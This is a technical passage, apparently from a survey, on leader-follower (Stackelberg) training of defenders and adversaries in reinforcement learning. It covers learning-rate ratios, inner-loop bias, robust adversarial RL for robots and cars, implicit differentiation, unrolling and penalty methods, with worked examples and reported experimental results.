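A two-variable linear system converges to zero when its coefficient matrix has a negative trace and a positive determinant. Here the trace is a − b and the determinant is 3ab, which is always positive. The players therefore converge only if the attacker learns faster (b > a). If they learn at equal rates, they move forever around an ellipse, θ² + θφ + φ² = constant.

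The cycling comes from the attacker's delay. Suppose θ is positive and φ is zero. The defender's gradient is positive, so θ grows, while the attacker starts moving towards its best response, φ = −2θ. Once φ falls below −θ/2, the defender's gradient turns negative and θ starts to shrink. But φ is still below zero when θ gets back to zero, so θ overshoots and the same thing happens with the signs reversed. A faster attacker has a shorter delay, which makes each overshoot smaller than the last.

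Steps of finite size make convergence harder, because each step follows the tangent to the ellipse and lands slightly outside it. Over many steps, the squared distance from (0, 0) changes by an average factor of 1 + a − b + 3ab per step as long as the players keep circling. With a = b = 0.1, the factor is 1.03, so the distance grows by about 1.5% a step. Doubling the attacker's step to 0.2 lowers the factor to 0.96, and the distance shrinks by about 2% a step. When the defender's step is 0.1, the attacker's step must exceed 0.143 for the distance to shrink. If the defender's step is ⅓ or more, no attacker step is large enough.

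The table compares the schedules on this game with exact gradients and a defender step of 0.1.

| Schedule | Batches per round | Long-run change in distance per round |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, attacker step 0.1 | 1 | +1.5% |
| Alternating, 1 step of 0.1 each | 2 | −0.5% |
| Alternating, 10 steps of 0.1 each | 20 | −5% |
| Alternating, 11 steps of 0.1 each | 22 | +12% |
| Alternating, 20 steps of 0.1 each | 40 | 13 times as far |
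| Two rates, attacker step 0.2 | 1 | −2% |
| Two rates, attacker step 0.5 | 1 | −13% |
| Inner loop, 3 attacker steps of 0.5 from φ = 0 | 4 | −25% |

Taking turns helps a little even at equal rates, because each player responds to the other's latest move. Even if the follower takes only one step per round, the leader's gradient uses the follower's new parameters, whereas a simultaneous update uses the old ones. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) points out the same difference in a game between a policy and a learned model of its environment.

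Long blocks of defender steps are dangerous for a different reason. Against a fixed attack, J curves upward in θ, so the defender can raise its return without limit by moving θ away from zero. Each additional step moves θ further, and the attacker then settles on an extreme response. In this game, training becomes unstable when the block grows from ten steps to eleven. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the limiting case, in which both players compute full best responses to each other, and also tested simultaneous gradient steps. On a set of control tasks, they found these methods either slow or unstable. They conclude that the follower should learn very quickly and the leader slowly.

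Using two learning rates, with an attacker step of 0.5, does better per batch than the inner loop in the table. An inner loop is still useful when the attacker cannot take larger steps. A large step magnifies the noise in gradients estimated from episodes and can overshoot where the return curves sharply. Taking several moderate steps with the defence fixed avoids both problems but needs more episodes.

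### How much faster the attacker must be

The threshold of equal rates is peculiar to this game. Take any zero-sum game with one parameter per player, and let α be the second derivative of J with respect to θ and β the second derivative with respect to φ. At a point that satisfies the Stackelberg conditions, β is positive and the determinant is positive too. The trace is aα − bβ, so small steps converge when

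b/a > α/β.

At a Nash equilibrium that satisfies the second-derivative conditions, α is negative, so any ratio of learning rates works if the steps are small enough, even with many parameters. Where α is positive, the point is a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, and the attacker's learning rate must be more than α/β times the defender's. The attacker then has to learn faster than the defender only if α is at least as large as β. If α = 50 and β = ½, for example, it has to learn more than a hundred times as fast. Nobody knows α and β before finding the equilibrium, so researchers choose the ratio by trial and error.

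### The bias left by a short inner loop

An inner loop avoids the question of rates if it brings the attacker all the way to its best response. A shorter loop leaves an error in the defender's gradient, and the quadratic game gives its exact size. Start at φ = 0 and let the attacker take steps of ½. Each step halves its distance from −2θ, so after n steps

φ_n = −2θ(1 − 2⁻ⁿ),

and the defender's gradient is

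θ + 2φ_n = −3θ + 4·2⁻ⁿ·θ.

The first term, −3θ, is the correct gradient of the defender's value, and the second is the bias. With no inner steps, their sum is +θ, which points away from the equilibrium. The sum is −θ after one inner step, −2θ after two and −2.5θ after three.

In general, let m be the fastest rate at which the defender's gradient ∇_θ J_D can change as the attack changes. Then

size of the bias ≤ m · (distance from φ_n to the best response).

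In the example m is 2 and the distance is 2·2⁻ⁿ·|θ|, which gives exactly the error above.

This bias did not change where the defender settled, because the loop started at φ = 0, which happens to be the best response to θ = 0. If every inner loop starts at φ = 1 instead, the gradient after three steps is 0.25 − 2.5θ. The defender then settles at θ = 0.1, and further training does not move it to zero. With two inner steps it would settle at 0.25, and with six at about 0.01.

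The defender can reduce the bias by unrolling, which means differentiating through the attacker's steps by treating φ_n as a function of θ. In the example, this gives −3θ + 4·4⁻ⁿ·θ, so each inner step reduces the error by a factor of four instead of two. Fiez and colleagues discuss unrolling in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where one network generates fake data and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish it from real data. Unrolling requires second derivatives, so it is not a first-order method.

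### How many inner steps are enough

The halving in the example is a case of geometric convergence. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition guarantees such convergence without requiring the attacker's return to be concave. Fix θ, write h(φ) for the attacker's return J_A(θ, φ), and let h* be its maximum. The condition states that, for some constant μ > 0 and every φ,

½‖∇h(φ)‖² ≥ μ(h* − h(φ)).

The gradient can then be small only if the attacker's return is close to the best it can attain. In particular, any point with zero gradient is a global best response.

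Suppose also that the gradient of h changes by at most L times the distance between two attacks. A gradient step of size 1/L then raises h by at least ‖∇h‖²/(2L), which under the PL condition is at least μ/L times the remaining gap. The gap after one step is therefore at most 1 − μ/L times the old gap. If the initial gap is G, then after n steps it is at most

(1 − μ/L)ⁿ·G ≤ e^(−μn/L)·G,

which is below ε once n reaches (L/μ)·log(G/ε). If L/μ is 10, about 69 steps shrink the gap a thousandfold and about 138 shrink it a millionfold.

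The number of inner steps needed to give the defender an accurate gradient is also logarithmic. The PL condition implies that an attack within ε of the maximum return lies within √(2ε/μ) of a best response, so the bias in the defender's gradient is at most m·√(2ε/μ). Halving that bound requires quartering ε, which takes about 14 more inner steps when L/μ is 10.

These step counts assume exact gradients. If the attacker estimates its gradient from batches of constant size, noise stops the error from falling below some level, and reducing it further requires larger batches or smaller steps. The number of episodes can therefore grow much faster than log(1/ε).

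Softmax policies can also violate the condition. Take the attacker from the previous section that plays an action worth 1 with probability p and otherwise an action worth 0. Its gap is 1 − p and its gradient is p(1 − p), so μ can be at most ½p²(1 − p). That bound goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so no single positive μ works for every p. Starting from p = 0.001, gradient ascent with steps of size 1 takes about a thousand steps to reach p = ½. Near p = 1, the gap after n steps is roughly proportional to 1/n, so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε steps. Proofs that assume the PL condition for such an attacker need a further restriction, such as a minimum probability for every action.

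### Warm starts and stuck attackers

A program can begin each inner loop from the attack that the previous loop ended with, which is called a warm start. The defence has changed only slightly, so the old attack is usually close to the new best response. In the quadratic game with a defender step of 0.1, a single attacker step of ½ from φ = 0 reduces θ by 10% per outer step. The same step from a warm start shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by about 26% on average, close to the 30% from an exact best response. A warm start also removes the lasting error described above. If the players come to rest, the attacker's steps no longer move it, so its gradient must be zero.

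An attack with zero gradient can still be a poor one, though, and a warm start can keep the attacker at a poor local optimum long after a better attack has appeared. The previous section's cosine game, J_D = cos φ − 0.2θφ with φ between −2π and 2π, is an example. The best commitment is θ = 0, which guarantees the defender −1. Suppose training starts at θ = −1, where the most damaging attack is φ ≈ −3.34, and the attacker fully converges after each small change of defence. The defender's gradient is positive, so θ rises. Once θ passes zero, an attack near φ = π does more damage, but the warm-started attacker stays near −π because that is still a local best response. The defender's gradient therefore stays positive, and θ keeps rising.

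This continues until θ reaches 5. By then the return recorded in training has risen to 1.57, although the best attack would lower it to −5.28. Just past θ = 5, the weak attack stops being a local optimum, the attacker moves to φ = 2π, and the return collapses. The defender turns back, passes zero for the same reason, and continues to θ = −5. Making the attacker learn infinitely fast would not break this cycle, because it already reaches a local best response at every step.

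Starting each inner loop at φ = 0 breaks it, because the attacker then finds the more damaging attack on either side of θ = 0, if θ is small. In a large network, nobody knows such a starting point. One can instead train several attackers from different starts and use the most damaging one, but this multiplies the compute the inner loop needs.

### A convergence theorem for two learning rates

Fiez and colleagues prove that giving each player its own learning rate can work even when both players' gradients are noisy. The leader follows the total derivative, which includes the response term, and the follower takes ordinary gradient steps. The leader's step size a_k and the follower's step size b_k must shrink slowly enough to sum to infinity but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum, and the ratio a_k/b_k must go to zero. In one experiment they use 1/k for the leader and 1/k^(2/3)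 for the follower, so the follower's step is ten times the leader's after a thousand rounds and a hundred times after a million. In the limit, the follower learns as if the leader were fixed, and the leader learns as if the follower had already reached its best response.

The version of the theorem most relevant to neural networks is local. The players converge with probability 1 to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if they start close enough to it and, in that neighbourhood, the attacker's Hessian is invertible and the attacker's updates are stable. Convergence from any starting point requires stronger conditions. For every defence, the attacker's updates must lead to the same best response wherever they start, and the defender's updates must also lead to a single point from any start. The cosine game fails the first requirement. A further result covers finite training time, but it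 gives a high probability of staying near the equilibrium only once the players have come close to it.

In zero-sum games, every stable fixed point of these updates is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. In general-sum games, the updates can also converge to points that are not Stackelberg equilibria, or cycle indefinitely.

The theorem does not cover a defender who follows only the plain gradient. In the quadratic game, the total derivative is −3θ for any attack, so a defender step of 0.1 reduces θ by 30% every round, however slowly the attacker learns. The plain gradient, by contrast, depends on φ, so the attacker's speed mattered above. Fiez and colleagues credit Jin and colleagues, among others, with convergence guarantees for plain gradients with separated rates in zero-sum games.

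Their experiments show both the leader's advantage and the cycling. In a simulated market with two competing firms, simultaneous updates led to the Nash outputs of 30.67 and 33.67 units, while the two-rate method led to 46 for the leader and 26 for the follower. By the model's formulas, the leader's profit is 12.5% higher than at the Nash outputs. In a second test, a GAN was trained to learn the covariance matrix of its data in 3, 9 and 25 dimensions. Simultaneous gradient descent cycled, and the Stackelberg updates reached the solution in fewer iterations. The two learning rates started out equal in that test and diverged slowly, which suggests that the response term mattered more than the difference in speed.

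### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

The best-known use of alternating blocks is in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Pinto, Davidson and colleagues wanted robot policies trained in simulation to work despite the differences between the simulator and the real world. They modeled those differences as extra forces on the robot and trained an adversary to apply the most harmful ones. The game is zero-sum, with the robot's controller as the defender. The designers choose where the adversary can push, such as at a walking robot's feet, and how hard it can push.

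Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains the controller for a block of updates against the current adversary, then trains the adversary for a block against the new controller, and repeats. Each block starts from that player's last parameters. Its authors wanted the adversary to keep learning because a controller can overfit to a fixed one. They describe their goal as the minimax equilibrium, which they take to be the same as the Nash equilibrium, and the schedule makes neither player the leader. The last block trains the adversary, so the finished controller has never trained against the finished adversary.

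The experiments used five simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum on a cart, and moving forward with a swimmer, a hopper, a walker and a two-legged "half-cheetah". Both players learned with trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change a policy. The baseline was the same algorithm without an adversary. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. In tests without disturbance, RARL had a higher average reward on every task except the pendulum, where the two methods were about equal. RARL's best policy scored higher than the baseline's best on the half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and the walker (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly lower on the swimmer (354 against 358) and the hopper (3,590 against 3,614).

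RARL policies also held up better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the ground's friction, and when they trained a new adversary against the finished policy. However, RARL used more simulated play. Both methods ran for the same number of iterations, but each RARL iteration includes extra episodes for training the adversary.

Pinto and colleagues noted that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a sufficiently strong adversary can always prevent the robot from completing its task. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, add that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. An adversary that is too strong can even make the final policy less robust.

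Giving such an adversary more training makes matters worse. Huang and colleagues trained a simulated car to merge onto a highway while an adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. They gave the adversary three updates for each update of the merging car, in line with the advice that the follower should learn faster. After about 20 iterations, the adversary had learned to block the lane before the merging car could enter. The merging car's reward fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there, and it learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. The game caused this failure more than the update schedule did. If one attack defeats every defence, the worst case is equally bad for all of them, so a defender facing a well-trained attacker has nothing to learn from. Huang and colleagues addressed this by changing the adversary's reward, which makes the game general-sum.

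### Linear systems where alternation fails

A simple control problem shows exactly how alternation can go wrong. Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), studied games in which the next state is a linear function of the current state, the controller's input u and the adversary's disturbance w, and the costs are quadratic. One of their examples has a single number x as its state:

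next x = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

The cost per step is x² + u² − 2.0736w². The controller minimizes the total cost and the adversary maximizes it, so the last term penalizes the adversary's effort. Both policies are multiples of the state, u = −k_D·x and w = −k_A·x. Without control, x grows 2.7-fold at each step, so the controller must first keep it from growing without bound.

Their first example starts from k_D = −4.6. Without an adversary, the system is stable because this controller multiplies x by 0.63 at each step. But when the adversary trains against it, k_A rises to about 2.47, where x no longer shrinks. The adversary has no best response with a finite payoff, so an inner loop would never finish. A starting controller therefore needs more than stability without an adversary.

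The condition that the authors require instead is robust stability, which bounds how much the controller can amplify a disturbance. For this system the worst-case amplification is

0.15·√((1 + k_D²)/2.0736) / (1 − |2.7 + 0.45k_D|),

and it must be below 1. It is about 1.33 for k_D = −4.6 and 0.95 for k_D = −6.6.

The second example starts from the robustly stable controller k_D = −6.6 and uses blocks of 100 updates. The adversary converges to its best response, k_A ≈ −2.56. Then the controller trains against that fixed adversary and drives the system unstable, even with extremely small steps. At k_A = −2.56, the adversary's effort incurs a penalty of about 13.6x² per step, which counts as a gain for the controller because the game is zero-sum. While the adversary stays fixed, this penalty keeps growing with x², so the controller gains by letting x grow. Its total cost falls without limit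 as k_D approaches about −2.92, where the system becomes unstable. The defender in the quadratic game could likewise gain without limit against a fixed attack. A defender who takes only one small step before the attacker responds can't exploit this.

Zhang, Hu and Başar therefore propose a double loop that fully trains the adversary before each controller update. The inner loop starts from an adversary that leaves the system stable, such as one that applies no disturbance. They prove that if the starting controller is robustly stable, the inner loop converges geometrically, so a logarithmic number of inner steps is enough. Every later controller is also robustly stable, and the outer loop approaches the optimal controller with an error proportional to 1/N after N updates. They also give a method for making a stable starting controller robustly stable.

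Their simulations complicate the case for a fast attacker. From robustly stable starting points, a single adversary update per controller update worked well, and so did simultaneous updates with identical step sizes. Some runs with several adversary updates per controller update failed even from such starting points. For these control problems, the starting controller mattered at least as much as the ratio of updates. The success at equal rates fits the analysis above. In these linear-quadratic games, every point with zero gradients is a Nash equilibrium, and the attacker usually doesn't need to learn faster near one. With a neural-network defender, a point with zero gradients is not guaranteed to be a Nash equilibrium.

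### Later variants

Alternation is still used. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trains a controller for small uncrewed aircraft by updating it against a fixed adversary, then updating the adversary against a fixed controller, as RARL did. The main change from RARL is the optimiser, proximal policy optimisation, a later algorithm that also discourages large policy changes.

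Other researchers have changed what the players train against or what they maximise. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes fictitious self-play, in which the adversary has one network that learns the most effective disturbances and another that imitates the average of its past behaviour. According to that paper, an earlier comparison found that this method trained more robust policies than RARL and avoided overfitting to the adversary's disturbances. The method worked best when the adversary also received part of the defender's reward. Averaging is a natural way to deal with cycling. In the quadratic game with equal rates and very small steps, the players never reach (0, 0), but their average position over a full cycle is exactly (0, 0).

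*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) explains that RARL alternates between training the two players because the minimax problem is too hard to solve directly when the return is neither convex nor concave. The paper's own method rewards both players for entropy, meaning randomness in their actions, as well as for winning. This bonus makes each player's objective more concave in its action probabilities, which tends to reduce cycling. It also moves the equilibrium, so the defender is trained for a slightly different game unless the bonus shrinks to zero.

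## The defender's gradient when the two rewards are not exactly opposed

Several common additions, such as an entropy bonus for the attacker, stop a game from being strictly competitive. The attacker's best response is then no longer the attack that hurts the defender most, so a small shift in the attack changes the defender's return to first order. The response term therefore reappears in the defender's gradient, and training the attacker for longer does not remove it.

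### Where the extra term comes from

One can write any attacker's return as

J_A(θ, φ) = −c·J_D(θ, φ) + B(θ, φ),

where c > 0 and B holds whatever the attacker gains or loses apart from the defender's loss. At an interior best response the gradient of J_A with respect to φ is zero, so

∇_φ J_D = (1/c)·∇_φ B,

and the response term is (1/c)·Dr(θ)ᵀ ∇_φ B. If B depends only on θ, the term is zero. A penalty on the size of the defender's own weights is therefore harmless. The game is no longer zero-sum, but the plain gradient is still correct once the attacker has converged.

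Other additions do make B depend on the attack. If the attacker receives a bonus τ·H for the entropy H of its actions and the defender's reward stays the same, then B = τ·H. Subtracting the same bonus from the defender's reward would keep the game zero-sum, but the defender's reward would then fall as the attacker's actions became more random. A bonus for the defender's own entropy can also bring the term back, because the defender receives it in every state it visits and the attacker influences which states it visits.

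A KL penalty works in a similar way. It reduces a policy's reward as its action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a language model that writes attack prompts, such a penalty keeps the prompts close to ordinary text. Other penalties on the attacker, such as those for computing time or the risk of detection, also enter B. If separate learned reward models score the attacker and the defender, any disagreement between them enters B too. The attacker then works towards outputs that its own model scores as successes, including some that the defender's model scores as harmless.

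When attacks are costly, the plain gradient credits the defender with whatever the attacker spends. Let J_A = −J_D − C(φ), where C is the cost of the attack, and let M(θ) be the attacker's highest attainable return against θ. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of M is −∇_θ J_D at the best response. A defender who follows ∇_θ J_D therefore minimises M, which is the same as maximising J_D + C when the attacker best-responds. The linear control game above had this feature by design, since the controller got credit for the adversary's effort. A company usually gains nothing when an attacker wastes money, so the plain gradient leads it to the solution of a different game.

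A designer can avoid the problem by limiting the attacker's choices instead of penalising them in its reward. If the attacker may choose any φ from a fixed set and only wants to lower J_D, the game stays zero-sum and the plain gradient is enough. *ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) does this with an adversary that multiplies the probability of each of the agent's possible next states by a factor. The product of the factors along an episode cannot exceed a budget η. *ACREL* proves that the agent's policy at equilibrium maximises its average return over the worst 1/η of outcomes, so a budget of 20 corresponds to the worst 5%. The proof requires a simulator whose transition probabilities the adversary can read and change. If the attacker's actual reward includes a penalty on its own choices, a fixed budget misdescribes the attacker, and the defender needs the response term.

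### A worked example

Let θ be how far a company opens a service to outside users, with 1 the most convenient setting, and let φ be the volume of abuse. The returns are

J_D = −½(θ − 1)² − φ and J_A = −½(φ − θ)².

The attacker does best by matching its volume to the openness of the service, so r(θ) = θ and Dr = 1. The defender's direct term is 1 − θ. A defender who follows only this term settles at θ = 1, and the attacker responds with φ = 1. At this Nash equilibrium, the defender's return is −1.

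The gradient of J_D with respect to φ is −1, so the response term is −1 and the total derivative is −θ. The defender then settles at θ = 0, where the attacker also chooses 0 and the defender's return is −½. Substituting φ = θ into J_D gives V(θ) = −½θ² − ½, which also has its maximum at θ = 0.

The plain gradient would still be 1 − θ even if the attacker reached its best response instantly after every change of θ. The methods below are all meant to add the missing −1.

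### Implicit differentiation

The most direct method evaluates the formula for the response term, usually with a small change to the Hessian:

∇_θ J_D + (∇²_φθ J_A)ᵀ (ρI − ∇²_φφ J_A)⁻¹ ∇_φ J_D

When ρ = 0, this is the exact total derivative. A positive ρ, called damping, limits the size of the inverse when the attacker's return is nearly flat in some direction. Huang and colleagues estimate every factor from episodes and call the result Stackelberg Policy Gradient. Yang and colleagues use the same formula in ST-MADDPG, where both players learn from one shared critic. The second derivatives come from the critic network, so they are only as accurate as the critic.

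Damping shrinks the predicted response. In the worked example, it changes the response term from −1 to −1/(1 + ρ), so the defender settles at θ = ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 0.09 for ρ = 0.1, 0.5 for ρ = 1 and 0.91 for ρ = 10. More generally, if the attacker's return curves downward at rate h in some direction, damping keeps a fraction h/(h + ρ) of the response in that direction. Zheng and colleagues prove that the update becomes the total derivative as ρ goes to zero and the plain gradient as ρ goes to infinity.

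Damping is also reliable only if ρ exceeds the largest upward curvature of the attacker's return by a clear margin. The return may curve upward in some direction if the attacker has not reached a local best response. If the curvature in that direction is 1, the inverse there is 100 with ρ = 1.01 and has the wrong sign with ρ = 0.5.

Estimating the second derivatives from episodes brings further difficulties. Let S_θ be the sum of ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) over an episode, S_φ the same sum for the attacker, and G_A the attacker's discounted reward. If the rewards do not themselves depend on the parameters, then

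∇²_φθ J_A = E[ G_A · S_φ S_θᵀ ].

Automatic differentiation of the attacker's sampled gradient, G_A·S_φ, with respect to the defender's parameters would give zero instead, because those parameters affect only which episodes occur and do not appear in the expression. A program therefore has to include the factor S_θ explicitly. Noise in the Hessian estimate also causes bias, because the estimate is inverted. If the true curvature is 1 and an unbiased estimate is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the average of its inverse is 1.33, so the estimated response is a third too large on average.

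For large networks, researchers avoid building the Hessian by solving (ρI − ∇²_φφ J_A)v = ∇_φ J_D for v with the conjugate gradient method, which tries a sequence of vectors and computes only the Hessian's product with each one. Yang and colleagues estimate that a product takes about 1.5 times as much computation as a gradient and that five products are usually enough, so the defender's update takes about 7.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Total training time only doubled, because simulating episodes took most of it.

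Their tests suggest that the response term can help, although for a different reason than in the worked example. Over 20 random seeds, a simulated hopping robot averaged 5,113.6 against its adversary with the term and 1,601.6 without it. Each robot faced the adversary it had trained with, so a weaker adversary could explain part of the gap. But the robots trained with the term also scored at least 2.2 times as high as the others under random pushes, with no adversary. Because the game is zero-sum, the benefit must come from correcting for an adversary that is still learning.

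Yang and colleagues also tried giving the adversary ten updates per robot update, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the learning algorithm. The robot's score rose only from 473.6 to 521.8, which was not statistically significant. It is still unclear whether extra updates can replace the response term, because the researchers did not try them with the shared-critic algorithm, which already scored far higher.

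In another of their games, a spring connects two carts that each balance a pole. When they limited one player to 30% of the other's force, it did much worse than its opponent under ordinary training. With the response term in its gradient, it did about as well as its opponent, averaging 4.57 in games with scores from −852 to 751. The term therefore helped the leader, at least in this small game.

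### A more stable inverse

Conjugate gradient can fail badly when the Hessian is ill-conditioned, meaning that the curvature is much larger in some directions than in others. Prakash, He and colleagues blame this for the poor results of earlier Stackelberg methods in reinforcement learning in *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (2026). Their algorithm, BLPO, makes the actor the leader and the critic the follower. The critic minimises its prediction error while the actor maximises reward, so the game is general-sum.

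BLPO replaces the follower's Hessian with an approximation built from a few of its columns. Let C hold q randomly chosen columns of a Hessian A, and let W be the small block where those columns meet the matching rows. The Nyström method then uses

(A + ρI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/ρ)·I − (1/ρ²)·C (W + CᵀC/ρ)⁻¹ Cᵀ.

The only matrix left to invert is q × q, however many parameters the follower has. The approximation treats every direction orthogonal to the chosen columns as flat, so the inverse there is 1/ρ. A small ρ can therefore produce very large steps, and Prakash and colleagues clip the result to prevent this.

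Prakash and colleagues compared BLPO with PPO on eight control tasks, with 15 random seeds each. BLPO learned clearly better policies on a walking and a hopping robot, needed fewer samples on two pendulum tasks, and roughly matched PPO on the rest. The Nyström version scored at least as well as a conjugate-gradient version on every task and ran faster. It also needed less damping, with ρ set to 50, compared with 500 in Zheng and colleagues' continuous-control experiments, 5,000 in Yang and colleagues' experiments on the hopping robot, and 10,000 in Fiez and colleagues' work on GANs. At values of 500 or more, damping removes most of the predicted response unless the curvature is also in the hundreds or thousands. Prakash and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix worked as well as conjugate gradient. Some of the reported gains may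 therefore owe little to an accurate prediction of the follower's response.

The convergence proof covers only critics that are linear in their parameters, and it requires a number of columns proportional to p/ε⁴, where p is the number of parameters in the follower and ε is the target accuracy. For small ε this is more columns than the Hessian has, so the proof does not explain why a few columns work in practice.

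A critic is also an easier follower than an attacker because its squared-error loss tends to have a well-behaved Hessian, while an attacker's policy has no such structure. Zheng and colleagues tested both orders of play and found that algorithms with the actor as leader always outperformed those with the critic as leader. They also found that an entropy bonus for the actor reduced the advantage of the Stackelberg update. In a small example with the bonus, the plain gradient and the total derivative behaved almost alike.

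All these algorithms need the follower's parameters, so a defender can run them against a simulated attacker in its own training program, but not against a real attacker whose network it has never seen. The response term therefore predicts how the simulated attacker would adapt, and a real attacker may adapt differently.

### RRL-Stack: an adversary that leaves the task solvable

Sometimes researchers make a game general-sum on purpose. The simulated car that could never merge, because its adversary had learned to block the lane, had nothing to learn from a zero-sum game. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues proposed RRL-Stack in 2022, which gives the adversary the return

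J_A = −α·J_D + (1 − α)·V*(φ).

V*(φ) is the highest return that any driver could get against attack φ. A second learner, the oracle agent, approximates it by training against only the current adversary. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the game is zero-sum. At α = ½, the adversary maximises half the defender's regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the defender's own. At α = 0, the adversary makes the task as easy as possible for the oracle.

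Suppose a blocked lane gives every driver 0, while a difficult but open lane gives the current driver 2 and the oracle 10. A zero-sum adversary blocks the lane. At α = ½, the adversary leaves it open, because blocking earns it 0 and the open lane earns it −1 + 5 = 4. Once the driver also gets 10 in the open lane, the adversary's return there falls to 0, so it can gain by finding a challenge where the driver still does worse than the oracle.

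The oracle's return is part of B, so the response term comes back. At the adversary's best response,

∇_φ J_D = ((1 − α)/α)·∇V*(φ),

which is generally not zero. In each iteration, the program plays one set of episodes between defender and adversary and another between oracle and adversary. It then updates the defender with the damped formula, moves the adversary one gradient step, and trains the oracle until it stops improving. The adversary need not be close to a best response after one step, so the formula is only approximate.

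In the merging task, with α = ½, the trained car learned to enter the middle lane and continue immediately to the far lane, away from the other vehicle. Huang and colleagues trained five policies per method and tested each in 48 episodes, at aggressiveness levels from 0 to 10 for the other vehicle. Policies trained with RRL-Stack had a much higher average reward and less variation than those trained against a zero-sum adversary or without an adversary. The comparison changes both the adversary's objective and the defender's gradient, so it cannot show which change helped.

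A second task, LunarLander, separates the two. It simulates a spacecraft landing, and an adversary delays the pilot's commands by up to ten steps. With the same RRL-Stack game in every run, the Stackelberg gradient gave steadier training and less variable results than the plain gradient with one or three adversary updates per defender update. This is better evidence for the response term, though it comes from a single small task. Compared with the other combinations of game and algorithm, the full method did best mainly at delays of zero to three steps. All methods did poorly at long delays.

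Policies trained with α set to 0.4 or 0.5 coped well with delays, while those trained with 0.6 or 1 were too cautious and those trained with 0 were not robust. Huang and colleagues also adjusted α automatically, choosing at each step a mixture that improves both parts of the adversary's objective. This performed as well as the best fixed values without a search. But the adversary's objective then changes during training, and so does the equilibrium that the players approach.

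Regret also gives a weaker guarantee than a zero-sum worst case. An attack that ruins the task for every possible defender produces no regret, so the adversary gains nothing by using it in training. Excluding such attacks is useful when they are artefacts of an overpowered simulation, but it leaves the defender untrained against them when a real attacker could carry them out and the defender could at least have limited the damage.

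### Differentiating through the attacker's steps

Unrolling avoids the inverse Hessian by following how θ affects each attacker update. If the attacker takes steps φ_{k+1} = φ_k + b·∇_φ J_A(θ, φ_k) from a fixed start, the derivative D_k of φ_k with respect to θ starts at zero and obeys

D_{k+1} = (I + b·∇²_φφ J_A)·D_k + b·∇²_φθ J_A.

After n attacker steps, the defender uses the gradient ∇_θ J_D + D_nᵀ ∇_φ J_D. In the worked example, D_n = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ, so the defender settles at θ = (1 − b)ⁿ. With step size b = ½, θ is 0.5 after one step, 0.25 after two and 0.125 after three.

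A warm start does not remove this error, although it did remove the lasting error of a short inner loop in the zero-sum game. Over many rounds a warm-started attacker does reach φ = θ, but the derivative counts only the influence of θ through the latest n steps, so the defender still underestimates the attacker's response.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses unrolling in a method called ERNIE, which trains teams of agents, such as the traffic lights of a small road network, to act consistently when their observations are slightly wrong. For each observation, an attack searches for the small error that changes the agent's policy most. The agent's training loss penalizes that change, and ERNIE differentiates the loss through all K steps of the search.

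The attack here is a perturbation with as many numbers as the observation, so unrolling takes little computation or memory. Bukharin and colleagues say it needs only two additional backward passes through the network. For an attacker with a million parameters, unrolling would require storing a million numbers for each step. In reinforcement learning, each step would also need its own episodes and an estimate of how θ changed them. Prakash and colleagues say unrolling has also proved unstable in practice.

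ERNIE improved robustness with every number of attack steps tried. In two traffic tests with ten random starts each, differentiating through the attack gave better results than using the same penalty without doing so. The method's main benefit in these tests was to prevent bad runs, since the best runs were equally good for all methods. As in Yang and colleagues' tests, the gain comes from correcting an unfinished attack. The agent's own task loss does not depend on the perturbation, so B depends only on θ, and the term would vanish if each attack were the worst possible.

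Unrolling can also lead the defender to slow the attacker's learning without reducing the damage it eventually does. Take J_A = θ(φ − ½φ²) and J_D = −φ, with θ between 0.01 and 1. The attacker's best response is φ = 1 for every θ, so all defences are equally good against an attacker that best-responds. But one gradient step of size 1 from φ = 0 takes the attacker only to φ = θ, so the unrolled gradient pushes θ down to 0.01. The attacker then does damage of 0.01 in training, but the damage approaches 1 if it keeps training. The unrolled gradient is exact for an attacker that takes the n unrolled steps from that start and then stops, which real attackers have no reason to do.

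### Penalties that need only gradients

Penalty methods replace the requirement that the attacker best-responds with a charge for failing to do so. The program chooses both θ and φ to maximise

J_D(θ, φ) − λ·[ max over φ′ of J_A(θ, φ′) − J_A(θ, φ) ].

The bracketed term is the attacker's shortfall, the return it gives up by playing φ instead of a best response. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when φ is a best response. A large λ therefore forces φ close to a best response. Kwon and colleagues (2023) developed such a method for general leader-follower optimisation in *A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) applied the approach to reinforcement learning in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*.

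The program trains two attackers. One, φ*, maximises J_A alone. The other, φ_λ, maximises J_D + λ·J_A, so it gives up a little of its return where this helps the defender. The defender then follows

∇_θ J_D(θ, φ_λ) + λ·[ ∇_θ J_A(θ, φ_λ) − ∇_θ J_A(θ, φ*) ].

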